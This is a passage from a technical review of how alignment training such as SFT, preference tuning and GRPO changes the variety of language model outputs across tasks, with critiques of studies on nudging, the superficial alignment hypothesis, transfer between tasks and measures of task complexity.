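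The paper concludes that SFT can amplify existing preferences but cannot introduce new ones. Its results support only a weaker claim, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor from just five to seven copies. The amplification was also among answers to one prompt, not between tasks.

The base-model experiment also supports Lake and colleagues' finding that a prompt alone can change how varied a base model's answers are. When three well-known metaphors preceded the request, 99 percent of the Llama model's time metaphors used a river or a thief. With three less conventional metaphors, the share was 29 percent.

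## Experiments that change one factor

Comparisons of released models mix different causes together. To separate them, some researchers have kept a model fixed and changed only the text it reads. Others have trained a model on one set of problems and measured the effect on a different set.

### Replacing the model's own opening

Branching factor usually declines during an answer, and it does so even when the prompt is a string of random characters. Yang and colleagues tested whether alignment training causes this decline. They let a model write normally, then replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of its answer with random tokens and had it continue from there. They compared the branching factor at the same positions in both runs, for three pairs of base and tuned models.

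In both base and tuned models, the branching factor jumped after the random tokens and then generally fell again as the model added its own text. The tuned models stayed much lower and fell back faster. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, varied only between about 1.1 and 1.4, and Yang and colleagues treat its curve with caution because sampling noise can distort such small values.

They conclude that generating text is enough to narrow a model's choices, because the model conditions on its own growing answer. Alignment training lowers the overall level and makes the early decline steeper. The evidence for a general narrowing tendency is good, since base models show it too. The jump is harder to interpret because the random tokens were meaningless as well as from outside the model, and there is little basis for predicting what follows gibberish. Inserting a coherent opening from another model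 would separate these two effects.

Tuning can also appear to equalize tasks if it changes the length of answers and entropy declines over the course of an answer in the same way on every task. Suppose that on every task, a base model has an entropy of 2 nats per token for the first 50 tokens and 0.5 nats after that. A task with 50-token answers then averages 2 nats, and one with 500-token answers averages 0.65. If tuning made all answers 500 tokens long without changing the entropy at any position, both tasks would average 0.65 and the gap would disappear.

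### Unexpected feedback in an agent task

Yang and colleagues also gave models a small agent task. Each prompt described a task, the current state, a partial plan and one feedback message about the environment, and asked for a revised plan and the next action. The four scenarios were a chess endgame, a warehouse robot, a faulty data-processing program and a rescue drone.

Only the feedback message varied. In the control condition, it reported that the plan was going well. In the adversarial condition, it reported an event that disrupted the plan, such as a cart blocking the robot's route. In the noise condition, it consisted of random characters.

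Bad news and noise both raised the branching factor relative to the control. The increase was largest in the less heavily aligned models and occasionally close to zero in the most heavily aligned ones. Variety therefore depended less on the message in heavily aligned models. This is equalizing across contexts, though not across tasks in the usual sense.

The strength of the effect depends on whether it is measured in branching factor or entropy. If bad news raises a base model's branching factor from 4 to 5 and a tuned model's from 1.2 to 1.5, the increases are 1 and 0.3, but entropy rises by 0.22 nats per token in both. Some tuned models show increases close to zero, which are small on either scale, so tuning probably does weaken the response in those models. It is less clear how much tuning weakens it in the others, and four handwritten scenarios are a narrow basis for a general claim.

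Yang and colleagues connect this result to the Cognac task, where a longer list of banned words raised the branching factor. They suggest that any unexpected content has this effect, but they do not measure how unexpected each message was. One could measure this with the log-probability that the model assigns to each message, then check whether more surprising messages raise the branching factor further.

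### Nudging a base model

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) describes a way to make a base model behave like a tuned one without training it. A large base model writes the answer until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small tuned model then supplies the next word, and the base model continues.

The method relies on the finding that base and tuned models disagree mainly where the base model is uncertain. Fei and colleagues generated answers with tuned models and looked for positions where the tuned model's first choice was not among the base model's top three. The base model's confidence was below 0.5 at more than 80 percent of these positions, compared with only 11 percent of all positions.

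The table gives average accuracy on eleven benchmarks, in percent. The small tuned models were 7 to 14 times smaller than the base models they nudged.

| Family | Large base model | Small tuned model | Large tuned model | Nudged base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several words. The Gemma base model solved 6.7 percent of the problems and the small tuned model 4.7 percent, but together they solved 86 percent. The base model must have had most of the ability it needed, since the small model replaced only about a tenth of the tokens in these experiments.

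Fei and colleagues always chose the most likely token, so their results concern accuracy, not variety. Yang and colleagues used the same method to study variety, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct nudging the base version of Llama-3-70B. On open-ended requests, the branching factor dropped quickly, and most nudges came early in the answer. On MMLU exam questions, it dropped more slowly but still substantially.

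This suggests that a few early words can move a base model into text with few alternatives. It agrees with the earlier finding that opening with "Sure! Happy to help." made a base model's metaphors much more alike. But nudging intervenes where the base model is most uncertain, so almost any fixed word might lower the measured branching factor somewhat. A good control would insert the base model's own most likely word at the same points. If the tuned model's words lowered the branching factor more than this control did, the extra drop would be due to the words themselves.

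### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Yang and colleagues take the nudging result as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities before alignment training, which only teaches it which formats to use with people. The idea comes from LIMA, a 2023 paper that found 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to align a model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* also cites as support that developers can adapt base models by changing only a few parameters, or with a well-designed prompt and no training.

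The same paper notes that "knowledge" and "format" lack precise definitions, and that critics have found many tasks on which performance stops improving only after a lot of fine-tuning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and tuned models is stylistic, but argues that reasoning abilities may be less superficial.

On this view, alignment training amplifies a kind of text that the base model could already produce. Its implications for differences between tasks are easier to see with a simple model. Suppose every answer belongs to exactly one format, such as a forum post, a textbook page or an assistant's reply. The total entropy of the base model's answers to a prompt then splits into two parts:

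H(answer) = H(format) + H(answer | format)

If training only selects the assistant format, the entropy over formats disappears and the entropy within that format remains. In a hypothetical example, two tasks each have 3 nats of entropy over formats. Within every format, the answers have 5 nats of entropy on one task and 1 nat on the other. The base model's totals are 8 and 4 nats, and the tuned model's are 5 and 1. The difference between the tasks is still 4 nats, but the ratio has risen from 2 to 5.

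Selecting one format in this way preserves the absolute difference between tasks and amplifies the relative one. Most of the comparisons of base and tuned models by entropy per token showed a milder version of this pattern, in which the gaps between tasks shrank proportionally less than the mean. But the absolute difference stays the same only if both tasks have the same entropy over formats. The gap narrows if the more varied task also has more variety in its formats, and widens if it has less. The hypothesis explains where a tuned model's predictable text comes from, but it is compatible with both the equalizer and amplifier accounts.

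The fine-tuning data matters too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested whether SFT brings a model's diversity to the level of its training examples. It trained four small instruction-tuned models on human answers to three social surveys, and separately on human solutions to programming problems. It then divided the average similarity between two model answers to the same prompt by the same average for human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model is less diverse than people.

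On the surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On the programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and training moved them towards 1 from both sides. With enough examples, the data matters more than the starting model. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis could reply that the models had already learned these human distributions before alignment training. Without a precise definition of a format, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their view.

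### Crystallization around a seed

If alignment training selects behaviour that already exists, a tuned model's behaviour might already be present in the base model. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* tests this with fifteen tasks that ask for a random choice from a fixed set, such as a die roll, a digit, a prime number under 50 or an integer from 1 to 500. It follows OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) and Tulu 3 (8 billion) from the base model through SFT and DPO to the finished model.

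For each task, the paper starts the model's answer with 100 different openings, from a playful drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is". It collects 2,000 valid answers for each opening, which gives 100 distributions per task at every training stage. In the base models, these distributions differ widely. When the task is to choose a digit, for example, one opening mostly produces 7 and another mostly produces 1. After SFT, the distributions are almost the same whatever the opening.

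The paper compares this to crystallization, in which a liquid solidifies around a small seed. The seed here is the base model distribution closest, by mean squared error, to the distributions after SFT. The paper takes the smallest set of answers that holds 90 percent of the seed's probability and tracks the total probability the model gives that set as training continues. By the end of training, this probability was about 1.43 times the base model's in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3. The exception was choosing an integer from 1 to 500, where it fell.

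The seed can also come from a different model family. The paper identifies the distribution from OLMo 2's base model that is closest to Tulu 3's average distribution after SFT. Tulu 3 gives this distribution's main answers more probability after SFT, and still more in the later stages.

The paper's claim that these seeds predict the outcome of alignment is too strong, because it chooses each seed by comparing the base model with a model that has already been through SFT, even when the two come from different families. It therefore has no rate of correct predictions to report. With 100 candidates to choose from, one may be close to the final distribution by chance, especially when there are only a few possible answers. The paper leaves identifying the seed before SFT to future work. One test would be to find the best opening on some of the tasks and check whether it also produces the seed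 on the rest.

The clearest result is that SFT makes the opening matter much less. Like the weaker response to unexpected feedback, this is equalizing across contexts. The paper does not compare how much the fifteen tasks differ before and after training, and that comparison would be a limited test of either account because all the tasks are forms of random choice.

Results on more open-ended tasks are weaker still. For random colour names and one-word metaphors about time, the 100 openings did not produce a recognizable seed in the base model, so the paper used the average distribution after SFT instead. Probability became more concentrated on that distribution's main answers during DPO and the final stage, but this cannot show that the base model already favoured those answers.

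### Training on one task and measuring others

All tasks share the same network weights, so training on one task can change the variety of answers on another. In *OMNI-THINKER*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on mathematics, coding, general questions and creative writing. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. A program checked the answers on the first three tasks. For creative writing, a language model judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

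After each training run, they measured the change in entropy per token on all four tasks. Training on mathematics or coding lowered entropy on every task, and training on creative writing raised it on every task. The change depended mainly on which task the model had trained on, and seemed to depend little on how closely that task was related to the one being measured.

Li and colleagues suggest that training changes something like the model's built-in temperature. Multiplying the weights of the final layer by a number λ changes the probability of each possible next token to

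p_new ∝ p^λ

A λ above 1 sharpens the distribution at every step, and a λ below 1 flattens it. Every task uses the final layer, so the change would affect them all.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues varied the sampling temperature during training and then evaluated the models at a temperature of zero. They expected a lower training temperature to help creative writing and a higher one to hurt general questions. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the model's win rate on creative writing from 78.3 to 82.5 percent. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced accuracy on general questions from 51.4 to 13.9 percent. Both results fit the predictions, but the size of the drop in accuracy suggests that training also failed for other reasons. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure a change in the model's temperature.

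If training changes entropy by the same percentage on every task, the ratios between tasks stay the same, but transfer can still keep tasks from moving apart. In the invented example below, training on mathematics halves entropy and training on writing raises it by 30 percent. Each effect applies either to the trained task alone or to both tasks.

| Situation | Mathematics (nats) | Writing (nats) | Gap | Ratio |
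|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| After both, no transfer | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 6.5 |
| After both, full transfer | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 2.5 |

Without transfer, each task moves towards the level its own reward favours, and the gap between the two tasks nearly doubles. Both tasks undergo the same combined change when transfer is full, and the gap shrinks by a third. Transfer would therefore support the equalizer account most clearly when the rewards push tasks in opposite directions.

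### From solved to unsolved questions

Diversity can also decline on questions for which the model has received no useful reward. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. They counted the distinct final answers the model gave to each question over all of training, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. They then drew an equal number of answers from the model as it was before this training.

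If all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, so none is better than the average and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Training still produced fewer different answers to unsolved questions than sampling from the starting model did, which would not happen if questions were independent. The model in training also solved more questions at first than the starting model had with the same number of attempts, but eventually it solved fewer. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones.

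The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the unsolved questions may not be the same in both cases. A question that the starting model solved by luck may remain unsolved in training, and the two sets of unsolved questions may differ in how many plausible wrong answers they have. Comparing only the questions unsolved in both cases would avoid this problem.

The spread is also incomplete. In batches of eight answers, a model trained in the usual way averaged 2.28 different answers on questions it had solved and 4.81 on those it had not. When Song and colleagues penalized repeated answers within a batch, the average stayed at 2.28 for solved questions but rose to 5.39 for unsolved ones. The penalty therefore widened the gap by increasing diversity mainly where it was already higher.

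### Whether this carries over to preference tuning

Preference tuning also updates weights that all tasks share, so some transfer between tasks seems likely. But the results from reinforcement learning may not indicate its size or direction. Song and colleagues could see the transfer because unsolved questions had no reward signal of their own. In preference tuning, every pair of answers has a preferred one, so the effect of a task's own training signal is much harder to separate from the effects of other tasks. Another difference is that Li and colleagues trained without the KL penalty that RLHF normally includes.

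The starting model may also matter. Li and colleagues began with a model that had already been through alignment training. The RL-Zero models that Karouzos and colleagues tested were trained directly from a base model and kept most of its diversity, even when the rewards covered only mathematics or code. The two studies used different measures, so their results do not contradict each other, but the RL-Zero results give little evidence that training on one subject makes answers less varied on all subjects.

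In the study by Li and colleagues, the creative writing task most resembles preference tuning, because its reward came from comparing two answers. Entropy rose on this task, whereas preference tuning usually lowers it. But the task and the type of reward changed together, so we cannot tell which caused the increase. Higher entropy also may not mean more varied stories. In *REI* (2026), which used GRPO to train a model to propose methods, entropy per token fell only from 2.11 to 1.94, but the variety of methods collapsed. Giving each type of method equal weight in the training data did little to prevent this.

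Direct evidence on preference tuning is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced diversity in summarization, both among answers to one prompt and across different prompts. The study found no meaningful difference in instruction following. Researchers could measure transfer in preference tuning by tuning copies of one base model, each on preferences from a single task, and testing every copy on all the tasks, as Li and colleagues did with reinforcement learning.

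## Task complexity as an explanation

The equalizer and amplifier accounts describe how tuning changes the differences between tasks, but they do not explain why one task loses more variety than another. Task complexity is a plausible explanation. Tuning might remove nearly all variety from simple tasks, such as naming a capital city, and leave more in complex ones, such as writing a story. But these two tasks also differ in how many answers are acceptable and in how much the base model's answers varied before tuning. Testing complexity as an explanation therefore requires a definition that ranks tasks without relying on how varied their answers are.

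Researchers have measured task complexity in at least four ways. Yang and colleagues count the information in the prompt, *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the length of a model's reasoning, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* uses the length of a computer program, and Karouzos and colleagues use accuracy on a benchmark. Of these measures, only accuracy is tied to a claim about how much training reduces diversity, and that claim is based on two tasks.

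### Information in the prompt

Yang and colleagues call their measure prompt complexity, C, and its unit depends on the task. On the MMLU exam, raising C by 1 adds one worked example to the prompt. On Cognac, a higher C means more banned words. Each step adds 25 words of plot to story prompts and 15 tokens to random strings. For news, a higher C means more headlines according to the main text, but 15 more words per step according to the appendix.

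These are different kinds of information. A worked example shows the model what an answer should look like, a longer plot narrows the subject, and extra random characters give it no useful information. C can therefore rank prompts within one task, but it can't show that a Cognac prompt and an exam question are equally complex, even if both have a C of 3. This limits what C can explain about differences between tasks.

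Yang and colleagues expected more information to make a model more confident and so lower its branching factor. The branching factor generally fell in news writing, but in Cognac it rose with the number of banned words. They report "no clear monotonic patterns" across all tasks and models. They show these results as plots, without a table of values.

For Cognac, they suggest that negated instructions are harder to process, but there may be a simpler reason. Information lowers entropy on average, but a particular message can raise it. Suppose a model would choose between four words with probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, an entropy of 0.94 nats. If the prompt bans the first word and the model obeys, three equally likely words remain and the entropy rises to 1.10 nats, so the model is less certain which word to use even though it has fewer options. In Cognac, the topic is a category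 in WordNet, a dictionary organized by meaning, and the banned words come from a subcategory of that topic, so the bans fall on words that suit the topic, some of which the model would probably have used.

Answer length also complicates the results. When the prompt contained almost no information (a C of 0), answers ended much earlier. Since the branching factor usually falls as an answer grows, adding information could lower its average just by making answers longer. When C was above 0, its value mainly affected where the branching factor started and how fast it fell, and the curves ended at roughly the same level.

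On MMLU and news, prompt complexity and model size had the largest effects on the branching factor after alignment training. But this ranking uses absolute differences, so a variable can rank high even if it raises the branching factor at one step and lowers it at the next.

None of these results shows whether tuning has a larger effect on complex prompts. The published ratios of base to tuned branching factor are averaged over all values of C, but testing the complexity explanation requires comparing the ratios at different values of C.

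### Reasoning length

*The Hot Mess of AI* asks whether AI models fail consistently or erratically. It samples at least 30 answers to most questions and splits the error into bias, the part that stays the same from sample to sample, and variance, the part that changes. Its main measure is

error-incoherence = variance / total error

The paper sorts questions into equal-sized groups by how long a model reasons about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on science, general knowledge and safety questions and on programming tasks. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning, so the paper treats the sorting as an implicit ranking by difficulty.

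Reasoning length depends on the model as well as the task, and typical lengths differ between model families. To compare models of different sizes, the paper groups the questions by the reasoning length of a single reference model, Qwen3-32B. The groups are therefore the same for every model, but they reflect only how long Qwen3-32B reasons about each question.

A further experiment shows that reasoning length reflects more than task difficulty. The paper split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length. The longer answers were clearly more incoherent, though average accuracy was similar in both sets. Because both sets answer the same questions, question complexity cannot explain the difference. If reasoning length turned out to predict the loss of diversity, one would have to rule out the same effect before attributing that loss to task complexity.

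Error-incoherence also differs from diversity, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With squared errors, one of the versions the paper tests, the bias term is 0.02 and the variance is 0.18, so error-incoherence is 0.9. If the model is right only half the time, both terms are 0.5 and error-incoherence falls to 0.5, but the entropy of its answers rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats.

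In the paper's experiments, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than smaller ones' on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend is noisy. So the effect of changing a model can depend on how hard the question is. The experiments don't show whether the same holds for tuning, because all the language models in them (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family with reasoning switched on) are tuned. A study could test this by using a reference model to group questions, then comparing the diversity of a base model and its tuned version within each group.

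### The shortest program

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives the most exact definition of task complexity and uses it to restate the hypothesis that alignment training adds little knowledge. The paper first defines a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores an output for a given input. In school mathematics, the inputs are problems, the outputs are written answers, and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

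A program's score on the task is its expected score over the distribution of inputs. The complexity of task T at a target score δ is then the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90 percent of school mathematics problems from scratch is presumably very long, since it has to understand ordinary language and plan a calculation. But the program may be short if it can call on a language model. Writing θ for the model's weights, which do not count towards the length, the paper defines a conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) in the same way. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

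I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so nobody can compute these quantities exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit. The paper constructs such programs by storing compressed training examples and fine-tuning the model on them, by storing a small set of extra weights, or by storing a compressed prompt. The length includes the Python script and everything stored in it, but not standard software libraries.

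The experiments cover mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, with SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo 3. On some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a model to reach a strong score. Pretrained checkpoints could reach strong scores, but reaching their best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores.

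If a task's complexity is conditional on the model, tuning changes it. An explanation of what tuning does would have to use the base model's value, because the tuned model's value is itself a result of tuning. The ranking of tasks could also depend on the target score, as one task may need a longer program than another to reach 60 percent but a shorter one to reach 90. The measurements are only upper limits, so a task can look complex because nobody has found a short program for it yet.

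The larger problem for diversity is that a program can get a perfect score by giving the same answer every time. The tasks "name a prime number below 100" and "name the largest prime number below 100" can each be solved by a tiny program, which prints 2 for the first and 97 for the second. The tasks are almost equally simple by this definition, but the first has 25 correct answers and the second has one.

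The definition is flexible enough to fix this. A task could require sixteen answers at once, with the score being the number that are both correct and different. Its complexity would then reflect the variety the task requires, but could no longer independently explain that variety.

### Benchmark difficulty

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapses most on easier tasks with one dominant solution strategy. After SFT in the Think line, the model kept 36 percent of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it solved 92 percent of the problems, and 54 percent on MATH-Geometry, where it solved 50 percent. They write that the size of the collapse "scales with task difficulty", but in these examples the harder task lost less diversity.

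They publish accuracy for six other tasks, which allows a wider check. The table gives accuracy in percent, diversity as the SBERT score, and the share of diversity left after SFT in the Think line.

| Task | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, after SFT | Diversity, base | Diversity, after SFT | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56 | 92 | 0.172 | 0.061 | 36% |
| MATH-Algebra | 50 | 76 | 0.146 | 0.054 | 37% |
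| MATH-Geometry | 21 | 50 | 0.198 | 0.107 | 54% |
| IFEval | 45 | 78 | 0.349 | 0.191 | 55% |
| HumanEval | 2 | 87 | 0.411 | 0.109 | 27% |
| MBPP | 24 | 41 | 0.291 | 0.081 | 28% |
| CRUXEval | 16 | 19 | 0.239 | 0.095 | 40% |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 10 | 0.353 | 0.119 | 34% |

The three mathematics tasks follow the claimed order, but the eight tasks together do not. If easier tasks collapse more, accuracy should correlate negatively with the share of diversity kept. The rank correlation between the share kept and accuracy is −0.02 for accuracy after SFT and 0.38 for the base model's accuracy. IFEval is fairly easy for the tuned model but kept the largest share, while TruthfulQA is the hardest of the eight and lost about two thirds of its diversity.

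Even on mathematics, mistakes explain part of the pattern. Half the model's geometry answers were wrong, and wrong answers add variety. Among correct answers alone, the share kept was 44 percent on GSM8K, 43 percent on algebra and 55 percent on geometry. The gap between GSM8K and geometry narrowed from 18 points to 11, and algebra no longer fell between them.

Accuracy is also a questionable way to rank benchmarks by difficulty. The base model did far better on MBPP than on HumanEval, and after SFT the reverse was true, although both consist of short programming problems. A base model can fail a programming test by adding stray text around a correct solution, so a failure is weak evidence that the problem was hard. The two accuracy columns rank the tasks differently largely because of HumanEval. Their rank correlation is 0.45 with it and 0.93 without it.

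Some of the largest losses were on tasks with no obvious dominant solution. The finished Think model kept 20 percent on XSum, 21 percent on TruthfulQA and 22 percent on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the losses on the value questions to the Think line's narrow SFT data, an explanation that doesn't involve task difficulty.

### When complexity stands in for base variety

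A correlation between complexity and lost diversity could also arise because the base model's outputs are more varied on complex tasks, so there is more diversity to lose. In the invented example below, tuning removes 60 percent of the entropy from each of four simple tasks and four complex ones.

| Base entropy | Number of simple tasks | Number of complex tasks | Entropy lost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
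| 0.5 nats | 3 | 1 | 0.3 nats |
| 1.5 nats | 1 | 3 | 0.9 nats |

Simple tasks lose 0.45 nats on average and complex tasks 0.75, but complexity does not predict the loss once base entropy is held fixed. A simple and a complex task with the same base entropy lose exactly the same amount.

Measuring the loss as a share of base entropy would solve the problem here, because every task loses 60 percent, but it does not work in general. If tuning instead brought every task down to 0.2 nats, tasks that started at 0.5 nats would lose 60 percent and those that started at 1.5 would lose 87 percent. The average loss would be 67 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones, even though complexity again had no effect of its own.

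The eight tasks that Karouzos and colleagues scored show something similar. Taking low accuracy in the base model as the sign of a difficult task, more difficult tasks lost more diversity in absolute terms after SFT, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between accuracy and loss. However, low accuracy went together with high base diversity (−0.76), and base diversity almost determined the loss (0.90). The correlation between accuracy (A) and loss (L) with base diversity (B) held fixed is

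(r_AL − r_AB · r_LB) / √( (1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_LB²) )

which comes to about 0.25. The apparent effect of difficulty disappears and the sign changes. Karouzos and colleagues also report a second set of accuracy figures, in which the base model does much better on HumanEval. Those figures give −0.12, which is also close to zero.

Base diversity and loss are highly correlated partly because a task cannot lose more diversity than it had, which is a good reason to control for base diversity. With only eight tasks, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in magnitude before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so even the original −0.62 could be accidental. The calculation shows how easily the confound arises, but it cannot establish that difficulty has no effect.

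Holding base variety fixed is also the wrong choice for some questions. If complexity makes the base model's outputs more varied, controlling for base variety removes part of complexity's real effect. But the equalizer and amplifier accounts already start from base variety, so complexity improves on them only if it predicts what happens to two tasks that began with the same variety.

Answer length and the number of acceptable answers also confound comparisons of task complexity. Hard questions often need long answers, and entropy per token tends to fall as an answer goes on. The number of acceptable answers need not track complexity. A competition problem may take pages of reasoning and have one solution, while naming a colour is easy and has dozens of acceptable answers. Most comparisons set easy factual questions against open-ended writing, which changes both complexity and the number of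 acceptable answers. A better experiment would include simple tasks with one acceptable answer, simple tasks with many, and complex tasks of both kinds.

### How many different answers a task calls for

Sorting tasks by their number of acceptable answers may be more useful than sorting them by complexity. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* takes this approach with its measure of functional diversity. For instance, if strategy is what matters, two proofs that use the same strategy but different wording would count as one answer.

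With tasks sorted this way, we can ask whether tuning removes variety selectively, ideally taking the most from tasks with one right answer and the least from tasks where people want a choice. The fifteen tasks that Karouzos and colleagues measured allow a rough test. The table gives the average share of the base model's SBERT diversity that each finished model kept, leaving out IFEval and TruthfulQA, which fit none of the groups well.

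| Type of task | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | 45% | 45% |
| Programming (3 tasks) | 32% | 24% |
| Summarization (3 tasks) | 33% | 34% |
| Open requests, stories and contested values (4 tasks) | 39% | 33% |

After training, the open-ended tasks kept a smaller share of their diversity than mathematics did. The low figures for programming are less worrying, since most of the loss on HumanEval came from removing wrong programs. Karouzos and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that current methods cannot selectively preserve diversity where it is useful, and these averages are consistent with that. Tuned models still vary more on stories than on school mathematics, but the base model did too.

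PRISM, which asks about contested values, is the clearest case. In the base model, answers to its questions were about twice as diverse as solutions to geometry problems (0.408 against 0.198). In the finished Think model, they were less diverse (0.091 against 0.122). If only correct geometry solutions are counted, the two were about equally diverse, both at 0.091.

SBERT may exaggerate this, because two answers on the same topic can have similar vectors even when they take opposite sides. The NLI measure, which detects contradictions, barely changed on PRISM in the Think line, from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04. Values above 1 mean answers contradict each other more than they agree. In the Instruct line, it fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the contradictions in the Think model's answers reflect different viewpoints or inconsistency.

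Sorting tasks by how much variety people want also depends on how they use the answers. A user with a mathematics problem wants one solution, but a developer may sample sixteen and keep the most common result, a method called majority voting. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points for the base model and by 0.4 for the finished Think model. The Think model was already at 93 percent and had little room to improve, so comparing models with equal accuracy is more informative. On the algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both solved about 49 percent at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

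Majority voting lowered accuracy for every model on TruthfulQA, where the most common answer is often the misconception that the question tests for. GSM8K and TruthfulQA both require a single true answer, but varied attempts help a majority vote only if the correct answer is also the most common one.
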